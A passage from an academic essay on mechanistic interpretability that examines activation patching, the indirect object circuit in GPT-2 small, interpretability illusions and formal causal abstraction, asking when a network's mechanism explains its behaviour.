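In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) applied these methods to an entire behaviour in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and they subtracted the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, this difference between the right and wrong names averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

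The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. For the corrupted sentences, Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. They then worked backwards from the output using path patching, which sends the patched value only to the components the researcher chooses. All other components receive the original value.

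They first looked for heads that affect the output directly. Corrupting the direct path to the output from any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply reduced the logit difference. These "name movers" attend to a name and copy it to the output. To test the copying, the researchers simulated each head attending fully to a name. The name was then among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

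Wang and colleagues used path patching to find what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name, and then earlier heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, and they describe its algorithm in three steps: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

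To test the circuit, they replaced the activation of every head outside it with an average over corrupted sentences. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model to check whether the two still behaved alike. The two didn't differ much when random heads or whole groups were removed, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal made them differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect.

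The 87% figure is also less impressive than it sounds. A smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit missed by 0.46. The smaller circuit left out some heads that make the right answer less likely, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that omitting such heads can make an incomplete circuit look complete.

I find the study's last experiment more convincing. If the model works by discarding repeated names, repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence that repeated "Mary" raised the share of wrong preferences from 0.7% to 23.4%, while repeating "John" instead lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit, but their account of the circuit did predict them.

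Later work has made the circuit's boundaries less certain. Miller and colleagues found that scores for this circuit and others are highly sensitive to how the ablation is done, such as whether researchers replace whole components or only the connections between them. In their view, the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, found the information more widely spread than the circuit suggests. In their experiments, patching only the strongest name mover never produced the right name, and they had to patch up to 11 heads to get close to the best result. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test case, reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of prompts right, presumably by a stricter measure than preferring one name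 to the other.

### Parts that stand in for other parts

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that do not normally move the name to the output did so instead, and the researchers called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network.

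We can add a backup to the small network with a third hidden unit:

h3 = max(0, x − h1), y = 2·h1 + 0·h2 + 2·h3

On both inputs h3 is 0, and the network doubles its input through h1 as before. But if we set h1 to 0 while x is 1, h3 becomes 1 and y stays at 2, so this ablation alone doesn't reveal h1's contribution. Two other experiments do reveal it. Copying h1's clean value into the corrupted run still gives a score of 1, and setting h1 to 0 while holding h3 at its usual 0 lowers y to 0.

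The same difficulty arose with the kidneys, but here an experimenter can simply prevent the backup from responding. The definition of an ideal intervention does not require this, because h3 lies on a path from h1 to y, and the definition requires holding fixed only causes off that path. So an interventionist who wants to say that h1 explains the output has to specify that h3 stays at its normal value. Holding h3 fixed does not reverse the explanation, since overwriting y still changes none of the hidden units.

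This kind of compensation occurs in more than one task. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reported that knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70% of the lost effect, so a researcher could still notice the remaining loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads from models of several families and sizes, using the full range of training text. The other components did not fully make up for the missing head, and the amount of compensation varied widely between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect.

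### Patching a direction within a layer

A layer's activation is a list of numbers, one per unit, and a concept may correspond to a weighted mixture of them rather than to a single unit. Researchers call such a mixture a direction, and a set of mixtures a subspace. They can patch a direction without changing the rest of the layer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats patching a single unit as the special case in which the direction lines up with that unit.

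Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching a direction can mislead. They used a network with three hidden units, which we can call a, b and c:

a = x, b = 0, c = x, y = 0·a + 2·b + 1·c = x

The input reaches the output through unit c. Unit a varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit b could affect the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant.

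Suppose we patch an equal mixture of a and b from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The patch has to raise the sum a + b from 1 to 5, and it splits the increase of 4 equally, so a becomes 3 and b becomes 2. The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. But if we copy the values of a and b directly, they become 5 and 0, and the output stays at 1.

This is a new form of Baumgartner and Casini's counterexample. The input changes the mixture through unit a, and the mixture changes the output through unit b, but in an ordinary run the input does not affect the output through either unit. The mixture passes the patching test by combining a's link to the input with b's link to the output, which a single unit cannot do.

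Makelov and colleagues reported a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task. They looked for a direction that represents which of the two names came first. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching it produces the desired outputs. They searched in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output, and in a multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8, a component that processes each position in the text separately. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP.

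Their paired prompts differ only in the order of the names, so "Mary" is the right answer to both. The score used above would therefore divide by roughly zero. They instead measured how much the patch reduced the preference for the right name, with 100% meaning that the preference disappears and higher values that it reverses:

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Wrong name predicted |
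|---|---|---|
| whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the effect in the MLP depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The direction in the residual stream does not have this problem. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, and such a direction can hardly be part of a mechanism the model learned.

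Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and think the evidence is weak. They interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since the model gets more than 90% of the prompts right and their own search in the residual stream reached about 70%. They also note that the preference can roughly halve without changing the model's answer, as when the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that an effect of this size matters, because several components usually share a signal and three such effects together would change the answer. Both points are reasonable, but the size of the effect seems less important than the contrast with the whole MLP, which has no effect of this kind.

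In a second case, Makelov and colleagues changed a model's answers to factual questions. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only produce the other prompt's answer, in which case we would learn nothing interesting about how the model recalls facts.

They also argue that the test for illusions can reject a good direction. The test removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the patch still works. For unit c, with x going from 1 to 5, they get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, but this depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than it was. They say in a footnote that restoring it to full length would make the loss greater, but the arithmetic gives an output of 5, which is no loss. Their broader point still holds, because the test does not distinguish the two directions in this network. The misleading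 mixture of a and b also gives 5 at full length, and 2.6 without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, since a change of coordinates would swap the roles.

By 2025 some researchers were designing their methods with this problem in mind. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method that selects subspaces because they are nearly independent of one another, not because of the size of their effects. Its experiments patch the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues had recommended.

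Tanyel and Ayvaz ask when part of a layer can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole layer. This is exact in the network with units a, b and c. Patching the mixture a + b raises the output by 4, patching a − b lowers it by 4, and patching c raises it by 4, for a total of 4. The mixture a + b seems powerful only because the patch leaves out a − b, which would have cancelled its effect.

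They also trace such excesses largely to the training objective. On the film reviews, alignment search found a direction in the readout of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, that had three times the effect of replacing the whole input. The objective used to train the direction rewarded ever larger effects. When they changed only the objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. They obtained this result at the readout in fourteen models. A large effect from a learned direction is therefore weak evidence on its own, and researchers should compare it with the effect of patching the whole state.

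Makelov and colleagues' warning has held up better than their test. Even in the misleading cases, the patched direction causes the output in the patched run, and not the other way round. But the patched run does not show that the same direction carries the signal when nobody intervenes, which is what an explanation of the model's ordinary behaviour requires.

### Which claims patching supports

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about networks into Pearl's three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. One example is a model that refuses some requests. If recordings from a layer predict refusals, a researcher may say that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, she may say so for the prompts she tested, but not that she has found *the* mechanism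 of refusal, because other components might have the same effect. These restrictions concern uniqueness and generality. They don't affect the direction of the claim, since an activation that is one of several causes of an output is still a cause of it.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. In a typical case, a paper described a patching result with the word "encodes" or as "the circuit". The figure is rough because, as they acknowledge, such words may reflect the field's conventions more than what the researchers believe.

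They also hold that patching cannot show that a part was necessary for a particular output, because necessity is a counterfactual claim and they regard such claims as largely unverifiable without further supervision or assumptions. This seems too pessimistic for a deterministic network, because a researcher can rerun the same input with one activation changed and observe the output. They are right that she must first specify what stays fixed. In the network with the backup unit, removing h1 leaves y at 2 if h3 is free to respond, but changes y to 0 if h3 is held fixed.

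## Formal definitions: what causal abstraction says about direction

A patching experiment tests one part of a network on one pair of inputs, whereas the claim that a network carries out an algorithm covers every input and every step. Causal abstraction formally defines that broader claim. It applies to the whole input-output function, so it might supply the direction of explanation that single patches cannot.

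### Matching interventions at two levels

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of causal abstraction for neural networks that starts from causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The low-level model describes the network, with one variable per unit, and the high-level model describes the algorithm. An alignment map translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables by giving each variable its own group of units and a function that computes its value from their activations. The map can ignore units that are irrelevant to the algorithm.

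Take a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1:

h1 = x1, h2 = x2, y = 2·h1 + 2·h2

A simple algorithm for the same task counts the inputs that are on and doubles the count:

count = x1 + x2, output = 2·count

The alignment map adds h1 and h2, so the hidden states (0, 1) and (1, 0) both translate into a count of 1.

| Inputs | Hidden units | Count | Output of network and algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
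| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 4 |

So far this is only agreement in behaviour. For the algorithm to abstract the network, the two must also agree after matching interventions. We can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the state it ends up in, or we can translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. Both routes have to give the same result for every intervention that has a translation:

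translation of (network after intervention) = algorithm after translated intervention

Suppose both inputs are 1 and we set the hidden units to (0, 1). The network's output drops to 2. The translated intervention sets the count to 1, and the algorithm's output is also 2. Setting the hidden units to (1, 0) gives the same result. Setting h1 alone to 1 has no translation, because the count could then be either 1 or 2.

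The states (0, 1) and (1, 0) can share a value only because they have the same effect. If the weights were 2 and 0, (0, 1) would give an output of 0 and (1, 0) an output of 2, and no rule could produce both from a count of 1. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) warns against replacing variables with their sum in such cases.

Researchers usually test an alignment with interchange interventions, also called activation patching. They patch one group's activations from a source input into a run on a base input, do the same to the matching variable in the algorithm, and compare the outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of comparisons that agree. The example has four base inputs and four source inputs, and all 16 comparisons agree.

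If the second input instead bypasses the hidden units, so that y = 2·h1 + 2·x2, the input-output function stays the same. But when the base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 0), copying both hidden units gives an output of 2, while the algorithm gives 0. Only 8 of the 16 comparisons agree, those in which base and source have the same x2. The definition can therefore distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour.

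### Algorithms that run backwards

An algorithm might also have the right variables in the wrong order. Suppose it computes the output directly from the inputs and then sets the count to half the output. It agrees with the network on all four inputs, but interventions expose it. With both inputs at 1:

| Intervention | Network: count, output | Backwards algorithm: count, output |
|---|---|---|
| set the count to 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 4 |
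| set the output to 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |

An algorithm that abstracts the network therefore has to preserve the direction of explanation within a single run. As in patching, this direction comes from the order in which the network computes.

Whether a backwards algorithm fails depends on which interventions we compare. An earlier definition, exact transformation, lets a researcher choose how to translate interventions separately from how to translate states. Beckers and Halpern illustrate the consequence with two models of the variables X1 and X2. In the copying model, X1 causes X2 to take the same value. In the unconnected model, neither variable affects the other. Suppose the only interventions allowed are setting X1 in the copying model and setting both variables to the same value in the unconnected model. Setting X1 to 1 in the copying model then gives the same result, (1, 1), as setting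 both variables to 1 in the unconnected model. Each model is an exact transformation of the other, although only the copying model contains a causal relation.

We can also reverse the copying model, so that X2 causes X1 and the researcher may set only X2. Setting X2 to 1 again gives (1, 1), so two models with opposite causal directions count as exact transformations of each other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a high-level model remains an exact transformation after losing one of its causal relations.

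Beckers and Halpern fix this by letting the translation of states determine the translation of interventions. If X1 = 1 in one model translates into X1 = 1 in the other, then setting X1 to 1 must translate into setting X1 to 1. Setting X1 does not change X2 in the reversed model, so that model no longer matches the copying model. They call this stricter relation τ-abstraction, where τ is the translation. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) adopts it on the grounds that exact transformation is "arguably too flexible". Strong τ-abstraction also requires that every high-level intervention have a low-level counterpart and that the match hold for every low-level intervention that has a translation.

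Agreement under interventions preserves causal direction only if the interventions include those that would reveal a difference in direction, which seems to be the right lesson for an interventionist.

### Fixing a state and explaining it

The alignment map also has a direction, because the hidden state (0, 1) determines that the count is 1, but a count of 1 does not determine the hidden state. One might therefore suggest that the network's state explains the algorithm's state, and not the reverse.

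The suggestion that fixing is explaining also gives the desired answer for the input-output function, which is that the mechanism explains the function and not the reverse. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that we can represent any behaviour as a causal model whose inputs connect directly to its outputs. The function is therefore an abstraction of the network that leaves out every intermediate step. The network fixes which algorithms abstract it under a given alignment map, and an algorithm fixes the function. The function fixes neither the network nor the algorithm, since the network with the bypass has the same function but a different mechanism.

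But one fact can fix another without explaining it, as a shadow's length can fix whether a pole is taller than 10 m. As with No De-Coupling, a parthood condition would exclude the shadow, but then the direction would come from parthood and the formal definition would add nothing.

The state that gets fixed can even explain an output better than the state that fixes it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow an example from Stephen Yablo. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Being crimson fixes that the target is red, but "because it was crimson" is a misleading explanation of the peck, since it suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet target. Similarly, "because the count was 1" explains the network's output of 2 better than "because the hidden units were (0, 1)", since (1, 0) would have given the same output.

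An accurate abstraction also isn't necessarily an explanation. The function is an abstraction of the network, so "the network doubles the number of inputs that are on" is an accurate abstraction, but it is only a phenomenal model. LIME, a tool that fits a simple model to a complicated model's outputs near a chosen input, has the same limitation. It gives the same explanation for any two models that behave alike, which its developers present as an advantage. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues reply that such explanations provide no meaningful information about the causal structure between input and output.

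### Relabelling a network one to one

The alignment map loses its direction when it is one to one. In the counting network, replace h1 with its opposite, n1 = 1 − h1, and rewrite the rules to match:

n1 = 1 − x1, h2 = x2, y = 2·(1 − n1) + 2·h2

Setting h1 to 1 in the original model corresponds to setting n1 to 0 in the relabelled one, and every other intervention has an obvious counterpart. Each model is an abstraction of the other by Beckers and Halpern's definitions, including the strictest.

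They also write that two different models should not be abstractions of each other. We can reconcile this with their definitions by treating models that differ only in their labels as the same. For models with finitely many states, relabelling is the only way each can abstract the other. The translation has to reach every high-level state, so the high-level model can't have more states than the low-level one. If each abstracts the other, they have the same number of states, so the translation must be one to one.

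Relabellings that mix units are harder to classify. Let h1 and h2 take any real value, and describe them by their sum s and their difference d = h1 − h2. If the hidden units are at (3, 1), then s is 4 and d is 2. Setting s to 6 and leaving d alone moves them to (4, 2). Starting from (1, 3), the same change to s moves them to (2, 4). So "set s to 6" does not correspond to any particular setting of h1 and h2. Whether the two models abstract each other depends on the definition:

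| Definition | Does each model abstract the other? |
|---|---|
| strong τ-abstraction | no, because setting s alone or h1 alone has no counterpart |
| τ-abstraction, if researchers may only set both hidden variables at once | yes |
| exact transformation with interventions that may depend on the existing rules | yes |

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use the last definition and call the two models "equivalent" descriptions of the same causal setup. They have a practical reason to be permissive. In a network trained to compare pairs of objects, researchers could not match groups of units to the steps of the expected algorithm until they rotated a layer's activations into new coordinates. This rotation is the same kind of relabelling as s and d.

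Abstraction is therefore like "at least as old as", which runs one way between people of different ages and both ways between people of the same age. It is asymmetric where the algorithm drops some detail. If a model explained whatever abstracts it, a network and its relabelled version would explain each other. It is more sensible to say that neither explains the other, because both describe the same mechanism. An account that says this needs something besides abstraction to determine when one description explains what another describes.

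### What does the explaining

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply these definitions to the old philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if we can first relabel the system one to one, using a permitted class of relabellings, and then group the new variables so that the algorithm abstracts it. They regard computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation and take a broadly interventionist view of it.

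Their main example is the task of comparing pairs. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. If A1 to A4 are the objects, coded as 0 or 1, the obvious algorithm has three steps:

B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0

B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0

Suppose a network implements this algorithm and outputs 1. The algorithm cannot explain the output by itself, because it would be the same algorithm even if no network had ever run it. The network's activations and weights do explain the output, but in far more detail than anyone can use. Knowing that the network implements the algorithm adds information about which differences between activations matter. The best candidate for the explanans is therefore a fact about the network, stated in the algorithm's terms.

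Geiger, Harding and Icard do not think that every true claim of implementation explains much. They describe a circuit that has D1 and D2 in place of B1 and B2:

D1 = 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0

D2 = the answer to the whole task, computed from all four inputs at once

C = D2

Nothing depends on D1, just as nothing depends on h2 in the small network. But we can relabel the circuit by letting B1 be D1 and letting B2 be 1 when D1 equals D2, and the result is exactly the three-step algorithm. Suppose the first pair differs and the second pair matches, so that D1, D2 and C are all 0. Setting B1 to 1 in the algorithm changes C to 1, but setting D1 to 1 in the circuit leaves C at 0. The intervention that formally corresponds to setting B1 also rewrites the rule for D2 so that it compares only A3 and A4, and the new rule changes C.

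By Woodward's standards that is a fat-handed intervention on D1, like touching the Mimosa. Geiger, Harding and Icard nonetheless accept that the circuit implements the algorithm if we permit relabellings of this kind, since the matching gives us full control of the circuit in the algorithm's terms. They call such implementation "impeccable" on a minimal interventionist view. That seems too generous, because an interventionist can object to the intervention on D1. The permissive definition also has an unwelcome consequence. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted relabelling lets any network implement any algorithm.

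Geiger, Harding and Icard use prediction to separate good explanations from poor ones. They find it hard to see what more we could demand of an explanation if we only wanted to explain one exactly specified behaviour of one system at one time. But researchers usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces correctly, and we explain this by the three-step algorithm, we should expect her to compare pairs of arrows correctly too. If she fails, whatever played the role of B2 represented at most sameness of faces, not sameness in general.

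An algorithm can also be a good explanation without fitting perfectly. For example, a network might follow the three steps but treat one mismatched pair as a match. A version of the algorithm with this exception built in would fit better, but the original may still explain more because it is simpler and lets us call the network's response to that pair a mistake.

These are good reasons to prefer one algorithm to another, but they don't determine the direction of explanation. If we judged explanations only by how well they predict, we would face Hempel's problem again, because a flagpole's shadow predicts the flagpole's height but doesn't explain it. Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid this problem for single outputs because their algorithms are causal models, whose steps already have an order. They don't argue separately that the implementation explains the function rather than the reverse.

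### Two inputs that are always equal

Jørgensen argues that causal abstraction can also misidentify the cause of an output. The example, from a post on the forum LessWrong called *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, is a network with two inputs, X1 and X2:

X3 = X1, X4 = X2, X5 = X3

The output X5 depends on X1, and X2 is irrelevant to it. The algorithm is a chain in which each variable copies the one before:

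Y2 = Y1, Y3 = Y2

Suppose that the two inputs are always equal, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. The correct alignment matches Y1 to X1. Jørgensen instead matches Y1 to X2, Y2 to X3 and Y3 to X5, which suggests that X2 causes the output. The definition in the post requires agreement on both inputs, with or without an intervention on Y2, which corresponds to setting X3. The last two rows add the inputs that never occur:

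| Inputs | Intervention | Network, X1 to X5 | Translation | Algorithm, Y1 to Y3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | none | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0 | set X3 to 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | none | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | set X3 to 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | none | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | none | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

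The wrong alignment passes every test on equal inputs. Tests that set X3 to the value it already has also pass, because they change nothing. The wrong alignment fails on both unequal inputs, whereas the alignment that matches Y1 to X1 passes on all four inputs.

The wrong alignment satisfies the definition because the definition considers only equal inputs and only interventions on the middle variable, so we never change X2 without changing X1. Matching Y2 to X4, one step later, does not satisfy it. Setting X4 to 1 on the input (0, 0) leaves the output at 0, but the algorithm gives 1.

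Jørgensen says that similar definitions have the same flaw, including the one in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues. This is true of their definition if we put both inputs in one group and leave the map undefined for unequal pairs, which the definition allows. Beckers and Halpern require the map to be defined for every state, and their strong τ-abstraction rejects the wrong alignment even if a common source always keeps the inputs equal. The wrong alignment ignores X1, so setting X1 alone to 1 corresponds to no intervention on the algorithm. But on the input (0, 0), setting X1 to 1 changes the network's output from 0 to 1, while the algorithm's output stays at 0.

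One could also question whether the wrong alignment involves any false claim. If only (0, 0) and (1, 1) exist, "take the value of X1" and "take the value of X2" are the same function, whichever one we write down. On this reading, the definition fails to distinguish X1 from X2 rather than identifying X2 as the cause. That failure is still a serious gap in an account of mechanisms.

Jørgensen expects the objection that the algorithm should count as valid because it agrees with the network on every input under consideration. Jørgensen replies that interpretability researchers want to know how a network computes its outputs, and to use this knowledge to predict new outputs. A commenter on the post shows that any abstraction can fail in a similar way, because for any finite set of inputs we can construct another network that agrees with the original on all of them but behaves differently on one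 new input. Jørgensen agrees and finds this unsurprising, but says the main point is that an abstraction can misdescribe the mechanism even on the inputs it covers.

Another comment defends explanations that hold for only some inputs. Networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they receive but fail on specially constructed ones, and we would still like to explain the usual cases. The commenter suggests adding the condition "x1 = x2" to the algorithm. Jørgensen answers that this would make the algorithm's predictions correct, but wouldn't make it a good explanation of what the network does on inputs that meet the condition.

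Jørgensen seems to be right about this, and interventionism explains why. Whether X2 causes X5 depends on what would happen if somebody changed X2 alone, whether or not such an input ever occurs. Similarly, a barometer does not cause storms, even in a region where its reading and the weather always agree. The puzzle therefore counts against definitions that consider only the inputs a network happens to receive, not against interventionism itself.

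Jørgensen doubts that there is an easy fix. Running the five-variable network on (1, 0) settles the question, but in a language model, two features of the text may occur together in every prompt a researcher has thought to try, and she may not know which unequal pair to test.

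## Proofs and exhaustive searches: how many algorithms fit one network

Jørgensen's wrong alignment passed its tests because the tests never changed one input without the other. But with a flexible enough alignment map, an algorithm can pass the test on every pair of inputs even though the network does something else. This matters for the direction of explanation, because researchers usually choose a candidate algorithm by whether it gives the right outputs. If they can then fit it to any network that gives those outputs, the fit depends on the network's behaviour and not on its mechanism. Saying that the network behaves this way because it implements the algorithm would then only restate the behaviour.

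### A map that contains the answers

Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted relabelling shows that this can happen. The theorem covers interventions that copy values from other runs, and it needs five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, which means that one could list them, as one could list all finite texts.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
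- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Every algorithm for the task then fits the network perfectly. If we ignore rounding, the second assumption almost certainly holds for an untrained transformer, the usual design for language models. The third can fail in a language model whose last layer is too narrow for every token to be a possible top prediction, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare.

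A network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, is enough to show how the proof works. It reports whether the inputs are equal:

h1 = 1 if x1 = x2, otherwise 0

h2 = x1 + 2·x2

output = 1 if h1 > 0.5, otherwise 0

This network has finished comparing the inputs by the time it reaches the hidden layer. The unit h2 records what the inputs were, but the output ignores it. The candidate algorithm instead stores the first input and compares it with the second later:

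v = x1

output = 1 if v = x2, otherwise 0

We can fit this algorithm to the network in three steps.

1. Number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and relabel each hidden state by writing its input's number twice, as (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on. Either label now identifies the input, so we can read the value of v from the first.
2. Copy the first label from one run into another. Copying from input 3 into the run on input 1 gives (3, 1), a pair that no input produces.
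3. Work out what the algorithm would output. Input 3 makes v equal to 1, and x2 is 0 on input 1, so the answer is 0. Then let (3, 1) stand for an unused hidden state that makes the network output 0, such as h1 = 0 and h2 = 31.

If we fill in all twelve mixed pairs this way, the network and the algorithm agree on all 16 comparisons. If we instead copy h1 or h2 directly, they agree on only 8.

The general proof does the same at each layer, using the spare unit to carry earlier values forward. There are always enough unused states, because activations can take uncountably many values and only countably many mixtures need placing. In the example, we filled in the twelve entries by running the algorithm, so the agreement is not evidence that the network ever compares v with x2.

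### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

Such a map may exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on real networks. They began with a small network that compared two pairs of objects and was right more than 99% of the time. They tried three kinds of map on it. The simplest assigned whole units to the algorithm's variables, the linear map could first rotate the layer's activations, and the non-linear map was an invertible neural network.

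With linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the first two layers much better than the third. With the non-linear map, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the weaker linear fit doesn't by itself show that the network no longer keeps the two answers apart by the third layer. The most complex map also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

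All three kinds of map failed for one algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. Its accuracy stayed at about 50%, roughly chance for a yes-or-no question. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small, since the network seems to retain the first object.

They then studied the indirect object task in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order both times (A and B, then A gives to B) or in reverse the second time. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet the non-linear map fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. After training, the fit was somewhat worse for the two small models.

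These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The small example suggests why they are possible. If the network instead reports whether its inputs differ, every answer is wrong. Copying a label from a run into the same run changes nothing, so the output stays wrong. But only 4 of the 16 comparisons are of this kind, and we are free to fill in the other 12, so the algorithm still scores 75%. With 100 inputs instead of 4, only 100 of the 10,000 comparisons copy a run into itself, and an algorithm could score 99% on a network that is always wrong.

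A high score from an unrestricted map is therefore not good evidence even about the network's behaviour, because it may reflect only the behaviour the researcher wrote into the algorithm.

### What a restriction restores

No linear map can fit the late-comparison algorithm to the small network. A linear map may rotate h1 and h2 into new coordinates and copy one of them, which amounts to copying a direction. Let a and b be the amounts of h1 and h2 in that direction, with a² + b² = 1. The run on input (0, 0) then gives:

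| Source of the copied value | Output the algorithm requires | h1 after copying |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 − a² + 2ab |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 − a² + ab |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 + 3ab |

The last row requires h1 to be at most 0.5, so ab must be negative. But then h1 is lower in the first row than in the second, so it cannot be above 0.5 in the first and below 0.5 in the second. The linear restriction therefore correctly rules out the algorithm.

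The restriction also changed the results for the language models. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did and came close to perfect only at the end.

Sutter and colleagues are inclined to treat the linear map as the right one but say that they cannot justify this formally. They also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned some of the task itself. If a researcher allows only linear maps because they rule out the algorithms she already disbelieves, her reasoning is circular, and ruling out those algorithms is not evidence for her view.

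A better reason for the restriction appeals to the network's mechanism rather than its behaviour. A unit usually starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it, so a weighted sum is what the network can use in one step. But a network has many steps, and later layers can use information that no weighted sum reveals. For example, the network might store the answer to a yes-or-no question in whether two units agree. A linear map would then miss a variable that the network uses.

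Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly. Some of their examples seem weaker than others. For instance, language models represent the days of the week around a circle, but a linear map could copy both of the circle's coordinates. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and point out that researchers never settled the same question for probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A complex enough probe can memorise the answers instead of finding them in the network.

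### Listing every candidate

These problems also arise without exotic maps. In a network of a few units, one can list every candidate explanation and check how many pass the ordinary tests. Maxime Méloux and colleagues did this in 2025 for very small networks that compute logical functions. Sutter and colleagues summarise the result as showing that many algorithms can align with one network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. So finding a circuit first and then interpreting it does not help. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe the relation between circuits and algorithms as many-to-many.

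We can do a search of this kind by hand for a network that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1:

| x1, x2 | h1 (only x1 is on) | h2 (only x2 is on) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

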